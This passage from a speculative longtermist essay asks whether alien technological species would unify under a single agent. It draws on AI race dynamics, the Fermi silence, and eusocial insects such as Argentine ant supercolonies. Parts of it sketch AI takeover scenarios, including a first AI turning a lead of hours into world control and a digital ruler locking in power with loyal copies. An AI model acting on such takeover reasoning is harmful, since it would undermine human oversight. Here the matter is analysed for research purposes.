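How short a lead could be decisive also depends mostly on the machines. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought a lead of a few hours could be enough, because the first AI could do decades' worth of research before the second started. A participant called finm replied that decades of one researcher's work wouldn't secure world control. Decades of global progress might, but the AI would have to do about 100 million researcher-years of work in those few hours. Doing that in four hours would take the equivalent of over 200 billion human researchers. Colbourn then said he meant decades of planning at the second AI's level of intelligence. That would be easier to achieve, though carrying out the plans would still take factories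 and weapons.

### Planets and their history

The number of rivals and the ease of copying vary much more between planets. Suppose several groups are each going to build an AI that can take over research, and each succeeds at a random moment within the same period. The average gap between the first and the second is

D/(k + 1)

where

- D is the length of the period in years;
- k is the number of groups.

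If D is ten years, the average gap is 3.3 years between two groups and six months between the first two of 19. The lead tends to be shorter when there are more rivals and longer when their levels of development are more spread out.

A planet of scattered islands might have hundreds of small states, some of them thousands of years behind others when ships first connected them. Ironworking was over two thousand years old in Europe and Asia when Columbus reached the Americas, where nobody smelted iron. Islands therefore make a huge lead more likely, and they make unification by agreement less likely because so many parties would have to agree. But if the islands have had radio and trade for centuries before the intelligence explosion, most of the gaps will have closed.

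On a single continent, ideas would spread easily, so technological leads would be short, but armies would travel easily too. If the continent had a large fertile core, as China does, one state might rule it long before it had computers. The species would then already have a singleton when the transition began, and the transition might break it up.

A planet that united early might also never develop advanced AI. An article on Econlib, an economics website, argues that no centralized society could develop interstellar travel, because science needs open criticism and technology needs competitive markets. If this is true everywhere, any species that reaches advanced AI will still have several rival groups when it does. The Soviet Union is a partial counterexample, since it put the first satellite and the first person into space. But it had a rival to race against and copy from, which a world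 state wouldn't have.

Nuclear deterrence depends partly on geology. Uranium-235, which fuelled the Hiroshima bomb, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium on Earth, and it decays much faster than the rest. On a similar planet two billion years older, the share would be about 0.14%. Its inhabitants couldn't make plutonium in a simple reactor fuelled with natural uranium, as the Manhattan Project did, and enriching the uranium would take far more work. They might reach advanced AI without any weapon that protects a weak state from a strong one, and whoever had a large lead could then take control much more easily.

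### Evolved minds

A leader's willingness to attack depends on how it values what it might win or lose. The earlier example of an all-or-nothing attack has a general form. If a leader holds a share s of the world's resources and values them according to their amount raised to the power a, it gains on average from attacking only if its chance of success is above

s^a

In that example, the threshold for a leader with a quarter of the world was 25% if a = 1 and 50% if a = 0.5. It rises to 87% if a = 0.1. Evolution could have given another species almost any of these attitudes. A species whose males risked death for a chance to monopolize mates might gamble readily, while one whose individuals lived for a thousand years and bred throughout their lives might hardly ever gamble.

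Humans can build armies and governments because they are willing to work for groups of strangers. A species whose members are intelligent, long-lived and solitary might have no states, just a very large number of individuals who trade when they have to. No one could conquer much or negotiate on behalf of anyone else. Loyal machines would change this more for them than for us. The first individual to own an army of robots would face no organized opposition and would have no generals or voters to restrain it. Its chance of turning a lead into control might rise from almost zero to very high in a few years.

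Even species that are good at cooperating could have got there in different ways. Tomasik suggests that a new species might curb infighting through authoritarian power structures, or through strong loyalty to an in-group that doesn't extend to outsiders. The first kind of species might accept a single ruler fairly easily, since its members already defer to whoever is on top. The second might form a few extremely cohesive blocs that could never trust each other enough to merge. (Eusocial species raise the same problem in a stronger form.)

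### Riché's series of races

Selection might make technological species more alike than these variants imply. Maxime Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, proposed that a space-faring civilization descended from humans would produce about as much value from its resources as one descended from aliens. His main argument concerns the "shapers" of such a civilization, the smallest group whose characteristics would give us 80% of the predictive power of studying everyone.

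Riché argues that shapers emerge from a series of races in which the winner takes nearly everything. Life made of carbon and water probably produces civilizations sooner and more often than any other kind. Planets that stay habitable for billions of years, with some instability to keep evolution moving, produce them first. On each planet, one intelligent species spreads everywhere and leaves no room for a second. Regions with good farmland, energy and waterways then pull ahead, followed by countries that favour science and economic freedom. Finally, companies compete to build advanced AI, and individuals compete to influence it.

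Each race eliminates some kinds of competitor, so the final winners on different planets should have a lot in common. Riché expects their species to be social, land-living and unusually good at learning from one another. He also expects them to have similar norms, because every civilization has to deal with free riders and dishonest agents. He adds that species which cooperate badly are more likely to destroy themselves. If he is right, the survivors would be better than average at reaching agreements, and so more likely to unify by treaty.

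None of this means that one agent ends up in control. *Homo sapiens* and industrial Britain each won a race without putting one agent in charge of the world. Riché guesses that Earth's shapers might be the 10 most influential people in AI if power is centralized, or the top 10,000 if it isn't. His argument holds in either case. It also gives more weight to civilizations that will control more resources, so we can learn little from it about species that don't expand into space.

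Riché's argument relies heavily on the mediocrity principle, the idea that we should assume we are typical until we have evidence that we aren't. Riché thinks we know so little about how a species' ancestry affects its distant future that we should expect about the same value from humans and aliens. The principle can justify giving an unknown species the same probability of a singleton as our own, but it can't show that the two will have the same outcome. Similarly, if we know nothing about two dice, we should expect the same average from both, but they will still usually show different numbers.

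Riché acknowledges that he hasn't reviewed the arguments against his claim. Some came up in the Tremlett discussion. The philosopher Will MacAskill objected that if people can make humanity's future much better or worse, there is no obvious reason to expect aliens' futures to resemble one of those possibilities rather than another. He thought we should ask how our prospects compare with those of a randomly chosen civilization. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, found the similarity implausible because he can influence what humans do but not what aliens do. Riché answered that his claim was about expected value, not control. That answers John's objection better than MacAskill's. MacAskill's objection also applies to singletons, because if human choices over the next few decades could decide whether we get one, other species could easily choose differently.

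The later races may also be too short to select for much. Jim Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* argues that competition favours agents who value expansion, within a civilization and between civilizations. He thinks the selection within a civilization is much stronger unless someone locks in its values early. A commenter replied that such selection requires many different agents competing over a long period, and that the people now trying to build advanced AI seem only somewhat keener on expansion than average. An early singleton would make civilizations less alike, because it would end the competition and preserve whatever unusual values its founders had.

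### What is left of biology once machines take over

Human-level organic intelligence may last only briefly before machines take over, according to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration. If so, we are unlikely to find aliens while they are still biological. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that any advanced alien civilization we meet is likely to be an artificial general intelligence.

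AIs would share many features no matter which species built them. Any AI could copy itself, run faster on better hardware, and perhaps merge its goals with another AI's. So the arguments about superorganisms and merged goals should carry over to alien species better than arguments about treaties between governments.

Biology could still matter by shaping the situation in which the first powerful machines appear. The makers' evolution and history determine how many rival groups exist at that moment (k in the formula above), how far apart they are (D), and whether they are at war. If 20 machines owned by groups that distrust each other take over at about the same time, they may stay divided for reasons that go back to their makers' ancestors.

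Biology's further influence depends on whether the makers succeed in passing their own aims on to the machines. If they do, the machines will carry on their makers' loyalties and quarrels. Another commenter on Buhler's essay expects that if they fail, the machines' values will be closer to a random draw from all possible values, which would undo much of the earlier selection. In a middle case, machines pick up attitudes that nobody intended to teach them. Today's AI systems, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing, may pick up human attitudes to risk and authority this way. Machines trained on the writings of a solitary species that lives for a thousand years would presumably pick up different attitudes.

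### Learning from one example

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni, quoted by Riché, points out that we have only one sample of a species that might colonize space. We don't yet have even one sample for singletons, because we don't know whether humanity will form a singleton. Suppose someone initially thinks the share of species that form singletons is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If humanity forms one, they should raise their estimate of the chance that the next species will too from 1/2 to 2/3, and if humanity stays multipolar permanently, they should lower it to 1/3. This assumes that humanity is randomly drawn from all technological species, which nobody can check.

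We can test some of the premises against independent cases in human history. States arose separately in Mesopotamia, Peru and several other places, so we can compare how valleys, plains and forests affected them. But because the people in all these places had the same evolved psychology, we can learn a good deal from the comparisons about geography and almost nothing about how a less loyal or more reckless species would have behaved.

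Other animals provide a little evidence about which traits are likely to evolve elsewhere. Eyes and flight evolved several times on Earth, which suggests they would often evolve on other planets, but technological culture that builds on itself has appeared only once. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in the Tremlett discussion, drew on Russell Powell's book *Contingency and Convergence* to argue that evolution probably doesn't tend towards such culture. If he is right, technological species are rare, and the accidents that produced them may have been very different.

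Buhler is more optimistic in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, arguing that simple reasoning can narrow down what expanding aliens would want. A commenter warned that ideas about alien life are largely guesswork, and that the current picture of aggressively expanding superintelligences may just be this generation's fashion.

### The silent sky

Alien species would give us more examples, but we can't see any. That is surprising if technological species are common. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) cites an estimate that the median Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is 1.8 billion years older than Earth, which is plenty of time for a species to have spread across the galaxy.

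A singleton could explain why a civilization stayed at home. In *UFOs*, Hanson concludes that aliens who could travel to Earth but had left the galaxy looking untouched must enforce a rule against large visible changes, probably through a strong central government. Without enforcement, a single group with self-copying probes could fill the galaxy even if everyone else objected. Hanson argues that such a government would have to form before the species had self-sufficient colonies around other stars, because distant colonies would be very hard to bring under control. Its rulers would then have a good reason to ban colonies, because they could escape the rules and threaten the rulers' status. Hanson offers this as the best story he can construct about UFOs, but doesn't claim that it is probably true.

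We can estimate how much the silence should count in favour of singletons. Suppose a singleton has a 50% chance of staying at home. Suppose a multipolar civilization contains ten independent powers, each with a 50% chance of staying at home, so that all ten do so only about 0.1% of the time. Finally, suppose there is a 50% chance that no older civilization ever arose near us, and a 50% chance that exactly one did. The probability of a silent sky is then

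- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if technological species form singletons;
- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001 ≈ 0.50 if they stay multipolar.

Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now give singletons 60%, or only 51% if the chance that we never had a neighbour is 90%. The evidence also disappears if we would have had many neighbours, because ten singletons would all stay at home only 0.1% of the time. Silence would then suggest that the neighbourhood is empty, however aliens govern themselves. Hanson's story avoids this problem by having just one civilization nearby, which arose on a planet seeded with life from the same source as Earth.

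Ćirković explains the silence without assuming a government that forbids expansion. He contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads from star to star, with a "city-state", which stays in or near its own planetary system and uses its resources more and more efficiently. In his view, the urge to reproduce and fill every available space is a product of natural selection, and minds that have left biology behind would lose it. He also argues that colonization would take a lot of resources and that communication delays would make a very large civilization inefficient. A highly efficient civilization would waste so little energy that we might not notice it. He says the absence of visible empires gives "weak probabilistic support" to this picture.

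Others give further reasons why expansion might not be worthwhile. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) describes Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum's proposal that rapid interstellar growth is unsustainable, and Bob Parkinson's that efficient city-states might contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that extra resources bring smaller and smaller gains in research and in solving hard computational problems. If the gains are logarithmic, going from one star to ten is worth as much as going from 10 billion to 100 billion, and an advanced AI might do better to trade resources away than to hoard them.

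Hanson and Ćirković explain why we see no sign of aliens with very different political systems. Hanson's quiet aliens live under one strict government. Ćirković thinks a would-be tyrant could take over an empire more easily than a city-state, because an empire keeps large military forces that its rulers can turn on their own citizens. If he is right about why aliens stay at home, we can't infer from their silence whether they have a single ruler.

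But Ćirković's explanation has a serious weakness: without someone to enforce restraint, nearly everyone would have to lose interest in expansion independently. Dave Moore, reviewing a paper by Hanson and colleagues for Centauri Dreams, objects that explanations of the silence based on alien behaviour assume that all aliens behave alike. The same objection applies to the groups within each civilization. Losing the urge to breed wouldn't remove every reason to expand, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. Buhler notes that even agents who don't value expansion might colonize first, to avoid being shut out, and pursue their real aims later. And software minds that copied themselves would soon compete for hardware, which would bring back natural selection.

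The enforcement could come from outside the species. *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent 2011) suggests that selection on a cosmic scale may wipe out species that advertise themselves, leaving only the discreet ones, whether or not they were unified. *Hidden universal expansion* proposes that an expanding civilization might hide temporarily so that others couldn't flee, but finds permanent hiding hard to justify.

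Fast expansion would give little warning even without concealment. If a civilization spreads at speed v, and c is the speed of light, the share of the region its light has reached but it has not is

1 − (v/c)³

This is 88% at half the speed of light, 27% at nine-tenths, and 3% at 99%. If such civilizations also prevent new species from evolving wherever they arrive, anyone who wonders about aliens must live somewhere that none has reached, and would probably see an empty sky even if expansion were common. Seeing an alien civilization expanding toward us wouldn't settle the question either, because a singleton could choose to expand as easily as it could forbid expansion.

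## Whether species with eusocial or collective origins would unify more readily

Eusocial animals, such as ants, termites, honeybees and naked mole-rats, live in colonies where adults care for the young together, generations overlap, and most members work instead of breeding. These colonies are so united that a technological species with similar ancestors might seem much more likely than ours to become a single agent.

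In an essay written with Rob Bensinger, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with AI that doesn't share their goals. He adds that a hive-mind species would probably find it easier to give AI the right goals, since it wouldn't need to rush. People rush because somebody else might get there first, so a species with no internal rivals could take as long as it liked. Soares makes the point about hive minds in passing and doesn't argue for it.

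The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that technological societies might merge into a planet-wide superorganism whatever their species' evolutionary origins. As people specialize, they depend more on each other. Few Californians, for example, could now survive as subsistence farmers. The most tightly integrated nations might also outcompete the rest. But countries already depend on one another for food, fuel and chips without sharing a government, so dependence alone doesn't produce a single agent.

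*The Science of Aliens, Part I*, an astrobiologist's column in Air & Space Magazine, is more cautious. It describes eusocial species as having strong cohesion, farming and elaborate housing, and proposes the naked mole-rat as a model for a species that might dominate a planet with an uninhabitable surface. But it expresses doubt that such species adapt well to change.

The phrase "hive mind" can refer to at least three kinds of species:

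- a eusocial species divided into many colonies, as ants are;
- a species of near-clones, who are separate individuals with almost identical genes;
- a physically connected mind, whose parts share memories directly, as the parts of a brain do.

Soares's reasoning holds for a connected mind that has its planet to itself. But an ant-like species with a thousand colonies would have a thousand possible competitors in a race to build AI, and each colony would have as much reason to rush as a country does.

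### Kinship and policing inside a colony

A gene can spread by making its carrier help relatives, because relatives are likely to have copies of the same gene. The biologist W. D. Hamilton turned this idea into a rule. As *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* states it, natural selection favours helping when

rb > c

where

- r is the relatedness between the helper and the one it helps;
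- b is the benefit to the recipient, in extra offspring;
- c is the cost to the helper, in offspring it gives up.

Suppose an insect could give up two offspring of its own to help another insect raise four more.

| Who receives the help | r | rb | Does selection favour helping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clone | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| A full sister, among ants | 0.75 | 3 | Yes |
| An average sister, if the queen mated with ten males | 0.3 | 1.2 | No |
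| A stranger | 0 | 0 | No |

The figure of 0.75 comes from how ants, bees and wasps determine sex. Males develop from unfertilized eggs, so a male has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to every daughter. Full sisters therefore share everything they got from their father and about half of what they got from their mother. If the queen mates with many males, most pairs of her daughters have different fathers, so their average relatedness falls. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* reports a strong association between monogamy and helping siblings in insects, birds and mammals.

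Only clones have no genetic reason to compete with each other. In most ant, bee and wasp species, workers can still lay unfertilized eggs, which become males. A worker who does this spends effort on her own sons instead of the colony, and other workers often stop her. Honeybee workers eat such eggs within hours, and some ants mutilate a worker they catch laying, according to *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004).

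Biologists first explained this policing by relatedness too. If the queen mates once, a worker's relatedness is 0.25 to her brothers and 0.375 to her full sisters' sons, so she should tolerate her sisters' eggs. If the queen mates with ten males, a worker's average relatedness to her sisters' sons falls to 0.15, so she should destroy her sisters' eggs and raise the queen's.

Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested this explanation on 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. Queens produced most of the males in most species, however closely related the workers were. Relatedness therefore can't explain why policing is so common. Hammond and Keller think workers also police each other because unchecked egg-laying would make the colony less efficient. So colonies, like countries, depend on enforcement as well as kinship for their harmony.

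Relatedness and worker policing do little to promote cooperation between colonies, because members of two unconnected colonies have a relatedness of about zero and no workers police both colonies.

### Why united colonies fight each other

Selection can increase loyalty within groups and hostility between them at the same time. *Who goes there?*, a study of termites, describes models in which groups fight over resources for many generations. In these models, groups whose members make sacrifices for each other win more often, so genes for helping one's own group and for attacking others can spread together. De Dreu and Triki (2022) note in *Intergroup conflict* that groups fight each other in many social animals, including insects, fish, birds and primates.

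Cooperation between separate groups is much rarer than cooperation within them. *The evolution of intergroup cooperation* (Rodrigues, Barker and Robinson, 2023) finds it mainly in humans, bonobos and some ants. Bonobos sometimes share meat with members of a neighbouring group, and some ants carry food from successful nests to neighbouring nests that are short of it.

Rodrigues and his colleagues modelled three groups living side by side, two of which can combine to eliminate the third. Selection favours the attack most strongly when the two attackers are established neighbours, and therefore related, while the third group has come from elsewhere. It also favours the attack more when attacks usually succeed and few young animals move far from home. If all three groups are established and related, selection favours leaving each other alone. The model allows for peace and even self-sacrifice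 between groups, but mainly among kin, and often as part of an alliance against outsiders. As with human states, such an alliance gives its members no reason to unite once there are no outsiders left.

Naked mole-rats may be a better guide than ants to a species with large brains, because they are mammals. Their colonies are the largest of any non-human vertebrate, with up to 295 recorded members, according to the biologist Mark Moffett's review *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant*. Each colony has its own odour, and its members attack strangers who lack it. In 1997 the zoologists Justin O'Riain and Jennifer Jarvis called this behaviour xenophobia. The animals are often very inbred, with an estimated relatedness of about 0.8 in some wild colonies.

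Not every eusocial species is so hostile. Cooney, Vitikainen and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of aggression and apparent altruism towards intruders in a primitive termite*, put termites into foreign colonies. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the residents were no more aggressive towards the newcomers than towards nest-mates, and were more cooperative, even though they could tell the two apart. The species belongs to an early branch of the termite family tree, and the researchers suspect that limits on time and energy make fighting less worthwhile for such termites. A eusocial species could therefore evolve without strong hostility to outsiders, though most of the well-studied ones have it.

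### The Argentine ant

The Argentine ant is the best case for unity on a large scale. In its native range, around northern Argentina, its colonies are usually tens or hundreds of metres wide. Human transport has carried it overseas, where some colonies have grown into supercolonies, which can keep expanding as long as they find suitable land. A supercolony has many nests and queens. Young queens stay in their birth colony, and groups of queens and workers walk to new sites nearby.

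Moffett reports that the largest supercolony occupies 1,000 km of California, 6,000 km of southern Europe, 2,800 km of Australia, and parts of New Zealand, Hawaii and Japan. It may have a trillion members in California alone. A worker moved from one of these places to another joins the local ants after at most a brief inspection. In *Supercolonies of ants*, Helanterä (2022) describes such colonies as perhaps the largest animal societies other than our own.

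But even this colony has rivals. Three smaller Argentine ant colonies hold land near San Diego and fight the large one along borders that are only centimetres wide but run for kilometres. Thomas, Payne-Makrisâ and colleagues studied these borders in *When supercolonies collide*. Every week, Thomas collected the dead from short sections of the border around the Lake Hodges colony, and she estimated from these samples that at least 15 million workers died in six months, according to UC San Diego. In Europe, the main supercolony has a smaller rival in Catalonia. Ants from the two colonies always fought when researchers put them together, often to the death, according to Scientific American's *Ant Supercolony Spans Thousands of Miles*.

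Fifteen million deaths would be about 0.0015% of a colony of a trillion, the same share as about 120,000 people in the human population. The smaller colony at Lake Hodges must have lost a larger share, but its queens can replace workers quickly. Wendt and others expect human states to unite partly because war has become too destructive to bear. A species with workers it could replace easily would face much less of that pressure.

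Moffett argues that these colonies became large because they kept growing overseas, where they found no well-matched competitors, and not because they made peace with their neighbours. The colonies have stayed small in the southeastern United States, where people have introduced many Argentine ant colonies as well as the fire ants that compete with them in their native range. If he is right, the Argentine ant is an example of one group outgrowing all others, as Davidson imagines a country might, and provides little evidence about unification by agreement.

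Mergers seem possible in some conditions. *Behavioral assays reveal mechanisms of supercolony formation in odorous house ants* cites an experiment in which hostile Argentine ant colonies met without barriers. Some fused and others fought until one colony was gone, and colonies with similar genes and scents were more likely to fuse. But large supercolonies seem unlikely to merge. *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles* found that ants from different supercolonies remained hostile in the field even when researchers fed them the same food. It also cites work showing that ants become more aggressive after fighting their neighbours.

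Breeding doesn't unite the colonies either. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* explains that workers kill foreign males and queens at the border, so very few genes cross it. Moffett thinks each Argentine ant colony is almost a separate species. Colonies may also split, because the scent of a part that is isolated for long enough can change until the others no longer recognize it. This may already be happening on Corsica.

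It isn't clear that a supercolony is one agent even within its own borders. The biologist Deborah Gordon denies that any giant colony functions as a unit. She and her colleagues found that ants at a site in California share food within local clusters of nests, and the researchers regard each cluster as a separate colony. Moffett replies that ants from different clusters accept each other as members, which makes them a single society. He is probably right about how to define a colony, but Gordon's evidence matters more here because a singleton needs a decision-making agency as well as internal peace. The ants don't fight each other, but nobody makes decisions for the whole 6,000 km colony, and the ants have no means of making a joint plan or noticing that a distant part of the colony is in trouble.

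### What happens to kinship when one colony wins

Supercolonies also present a problem for Hamilton's rule. Because they have so many queens and ants move freely between nests, workers often raise young they are hardly related to. If relatedness within a nest is 0.02, for example, selection favours helping only when the benefit is more than 50 times the cost. d'Ettorre writes in *The evolutionary puzzle of supercolonies* that we should expect cooperation to collapse as selfish genes spread.

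The useful traits of workers should decay too. Workers leave few or no offspring, so a gene that makes them better at their work can spread only if they help relatives who carry it. When they help everyone equally, the gene has no advantage. The biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann predicted in 1998 that the workers of large supercolonies would slowly get worse at their jobs, and that the colonies would eventually fail.

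The decline could take a long time to matter. Moffett invokes Lanchester's square law, a model of combat in which the strength of an army is

quality of each fighter × (number of fighters)²

An army twice as large can therefore match one whose fighters are four times as good. Supercolonies have so many ants that they can win with poor fighters. They showed no sign of collapse after a century in California. *Supercolonies* (2010), a blog post by Moffett, puts the number of ants in the average suburban garden around San Diego at about a million.

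The rarity of supercolonies is better evidence that they don't last. ScienceNordic's *Ants in supercolonies defy evolution* reports that only 15 to 20 of the 12,643 known ant species form them, or about one in 700. If supercolonies evolved occasionally and lasted tens of millions of years, we should see more of them. But they may also be rare because they seldom evolve.

d’Ettorre gives several reasons why cooperation can survive for a while. Supercolonies begin as families, neighbouring nests may still be related, and young workers may help closer relatives than older workers do. Supercolonies also compete with each other, and members of one supercolony are more closely related to each other than to their rivals. The last of these reasons has an important consequence, because it disappears when one supercolony defeats all the others.

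Relatedness in Hamilton's rule is a comparison with the population in which the animals compete. In a simplified form,

r = (q − Q)/(1 − Q)

where

- q is the genetic similarity between two members of the same colony;
- Q is the average similarity between any two members of the whole competing population.

If q is 0.6 and Q is 0.2, then r is 0.5, and members of the colony have good reason to help each other. If this colony then replaced every other colony on the planet, the average similarity between any two animals would be 0.6, so Q would rise to 0.6 and r would fall to zero. The members would be as similar as before, but helping a random member would no longer favour the helper's genes over anyone else's. A mutant that took help without giving any would spread, unless something stopped it.

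Kin selection therefore can't keep a whole species united the way it unites a colony. Policing or a shared culture could, but humans can use those too.

This decay would take many generations, so it would hardly matter during an intelligence explosion, but it would affect what the species is like beforehand. Technological intelligence would presumably take millions of years to evolve, and a planet-wide colony would have to stay unified all that time. By the time an ant-like species started building computers, it would probably have many colonies with a long history of fighting each other.

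### Could a colony species become technological?

Ants have farmed fungus for more than 50 million years without inventing anything else we would call technology. Air & Space Magazine attributes this kind of stagnation to eusociality, arguing that much of eusocial animals' behaviour is genetically programmed, so they adapt poorly when conditions change, while a species of individualists does better. But solitary insects are at least as inflexible as ants, so the cause may be insects' small brains. The magazine's argument would be weaker for a eusocial species with brains like ours.

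A eusocial or collective species might never evolve large brains. In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, Dornhaus (2026) expects problem-solving, tool use and learning to be common wherever complex life exists, because many animals on Earth have them. But humanlike intelligence has appeared only once, and she doubts that its usefulness for survival and reproduction is enough to explain it. She thinks it is most plausibly a rare accident of sexual selection, in which the human brain grew because it impressed potential mates, as a peacock's tail does.

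If Dornhaus is right, the accident should be rarer still among eusocial animals, because most members of a colony never mate. Queens and males could still choose clever partners, and workers would inherit the same genes, but the colony would have to feed thousands of workers whose brains used a lot of energy without helping them attract mates. But a colony might also gain from cleverer workers in ways that a solitary animal wouldn't, because one worker's discovery can benefit all the others. Sexual selection is only one explanation of human intelligence, so this argument is a reason to expect few eusocial civilizations but doesn't rule them out.

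Perhaps a colony could be intelligent even if its members weren't. The science writer Michael Chorost considers this in *Can Social Insects Have a Civilization?* (2015), an essay for Centauri Dreams. He first argues that separate insects could not form an intelligent mind because the colony would have no long-term memory. An ant that finds food lays a scent trail that others follow and strengthen, so the colony in effect remembers where the food is, but the trail soon evaporates. Language requires a large store of words and facts that is both durable and easy to change, and a colony of separate insects has nowhere to keep one.

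He then describes how a colony might acquire such a store. Larvae stay in fixed cells in the comb, and in some species they digest food for the adults. Suppose their feelers grew through the wax walls until neighbouring larvae touched and began to exchange chemical signals about what the colony needed to eat. Colonies with better-connected larvae would be better fed. Over many generations, the connections could evolve to work like those between brain cells, and the larvae could become the colony's brain.

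Even then, so much memory would have to benefit the colony enough to justify the resources it used. Chorost imagines such colonies on GJ 832 c, a planet 16 light-years away that may be over five times as massive as Earth. He guesses that the planet has scorching regions, frozen regions and a narrow temperate zone between them. Colonies in different zones could trade water for nectar and nectar for fungus, and those that remembered who had traded what would do better. Their signals might develop into a language, though Chorost claims only that all this is possible.

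Readers disagreed with Chorost from both sides. One objected that his failure to imagine an intelligent colony of separate insects didn't show that none could exist, and that alien chemistry might let parents pass memories directly to their young. Another thought that a civilization without intelligent members could only change at the speed of evolution, so its cities would be like termite mounds or coral reefs. Chorost's argument about memory seems too strong. A colony could keep records outside its members' bodies, as people do in books, although it would first need some way to write and read them.

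His story also affects how united we should expect such aliens to be. Each colony in it has its own brain, and the colonies become intelligent by trading with one another. Rodrigues and his colleagues likewise expect groups to help each other when food is plentiful overall but one group sometimes has what another lacks. If colonies can become technological only where trade benefits them, technological colonies would be less hostile to each other than Argentine ants are. But they would be used to dealing with each other as independent traders, not acting as a single agent.

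### Strangers, alliances and closed societies

Humans may unify more readily than most eusocial animals. Every member of a chimpanzee or elephant society has to know every other, which generally limits these societies to about 100 members. Ants can live in much larger societies because they recognize each other by a shared scent. Moffett points out that humans do something similar, so a person can walk through a city of strangers without fighting them.

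But in most ant societies, an adult can't leave one colony and join another, apart from parasites. People can migrate, marry foreigners, learn a new language and change their religion, and whole countries can join a federation. Two human groups can therefore merge without one killing the other, which should make P(A), the chance of unification by agreement, higher for humans than for a species that recognizes its members by an inherited scent.

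d’Ettorre thinks cooperation between groups helped humans to spread across the world. A network of connected groups could pass on inventions, which an isolated group could not. Any species that develops advanced technology may need something similar, because a single colony would have to discover everything for itself. A supercolony of billions might manage that, but a colony of a few hundred almost certainly could not.

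Humans aren't especially peaceful, though. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who cites evidence that humans are unique among primates in their degree of planned aggression. Humans are good at cooperating with strangers when it suits them, which has produced trading networks and federations, but their readiness to form alliances also makes their wars larger, as it did in the two world wars.

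In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), Tomasik reports Simon Knutsson's argument that a species could colonize space only if it cooperated instead of fighting endlessly. Tomasik replies with the point about authoritarian rule and in-group loyalty discussed earlier, that a species can stop fighting internally without becoming any kinder to outsiders.

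Ants are loyal only to their own colony, but no ant rules it. The queen lays eggs and doesn't give orders, and decisions come from many workers responding to each other and to what they find. So a technological species descended from something like ants wouldn't necessarily inherit the deference that could make a single ruler easy to accept. If its members would rather die than accept foreign workers, a conqueror might have to exterminate them.

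### How much each origin should change the probability

The probability of a singleton should be about the same for **a eusocial species of many colonies** as for humans. Agreement between colonies looks less likely, because they would be hostile, closed and perhaps very numerous. A takeover by the leading colony looks more likely. A colony with a decisive advantage would have fewer internal factions to restrain it, and it could accept enormous losses among its workers as long as its queens survived. It might also see no reason to spare its rivals. These differences change the probability in opposite directions, and we don't know enough to say which effect is larger. The probability should be somewhat higher for species whose colonies can grow without limit, since one colony might hold most of the planet before it has any advanced technology.

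A species of near-clones could be much more likely to unify, depending on how many clonal lines it contains. If all its members descend from one recent ancestor, they have little genetic reason to compete, and they could probably trust each other with weapons far more easily than humans can. But if there are many lines, each may behave like a colony. One kind of sea anemone on the Pacific coast of North America multiplies by dividing in two, and each clonal line covers its own patch of rock. The anemones live peacefully alongside members of their own line but sting members of other lines that come too close, which leaves bare strips of rock between the groups.

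Even a species with only one clone wouldn't stay uniform, because mutations would accumulate. The cells of a human body also begin as clones, and some still become cancerous. Near-clones also wouldn't all know the same things or agree about what to do. Their advantage over other species would shrink once they built AI, since any species with AI could have workers with identical goals, like the digital superorganisms that Shulman describes. So this origin should make a singleton much more likely if the species has a single clone, but mostly a singleton that forms before machines take over.

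**A physically connected mind** would already be a singleton if it were the only one on its planet. But natural selection works by favouring some competitors over others, so such a mind would most likely become intelligent as one of many, like the colonies in Chorost's story. A planet-sized brain would also be slow to coordinate. At about 100 metres per second, the speed of the fastest human nerves, a signal would take more than two days to travel halfway around the Earth, and a reply would take just as long. The brain's parts would have to make most decisions alone, and might diverge, as the Corsican ants may be doing.

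Several connected minds would be most likely to become one after they invented radio, because it would remove the communication delay. They might merge more easily than human governments do, if linking two of them let each read the other's memories and intentions directly. But each would have to give the other this access before it knew what the other intended, and a mind that had survived by competing with its neighbours might well refuse.

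## Whether one agent could keep control, on a planet and across space

P(H) in the formula above is the probability that a singleton, however it forms, keeps control. The 78 large human empires in Taagepera's data lasted a median of 130 years, and only 16 reached 300. Both figures fit a constant chance of collapse of about 0.5% a year, whatever the empire's age. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a singleton would need a yearly risk about 7,700 times lower.

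### Why earlier powers fell

Earlier rulers couldn't choose what their successors would want. Alexander the Great died at 32, and his generals fought over his empire until it broke up. Even a ruler with a capable heir depended on soldiers who could mutiny and officials who could steal. Foreign armies, new weapons and epidemics could also bring down a regime that had been secure for generations.

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AGI could remove most of these causes. A digital ruler would not have to age. It could design its soldiers, police and even ordinary citizens to support the regime, and would then have little need to spy on them. Better forecasting would prevent many mistakes. Once a civilization had discovered nearly everything there was to discover, no new invention could disrupt its politics. A world government would also have no foreign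 rivals.

MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This resembles Shulman's argument about loyal copies and has the same weakness, because copies of a man as suspicious as Stalin might well have plotted against each other. A ruler would do better with enforcers who cared about the regime rather than themselves.

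### How a machine could preserve fixed goals

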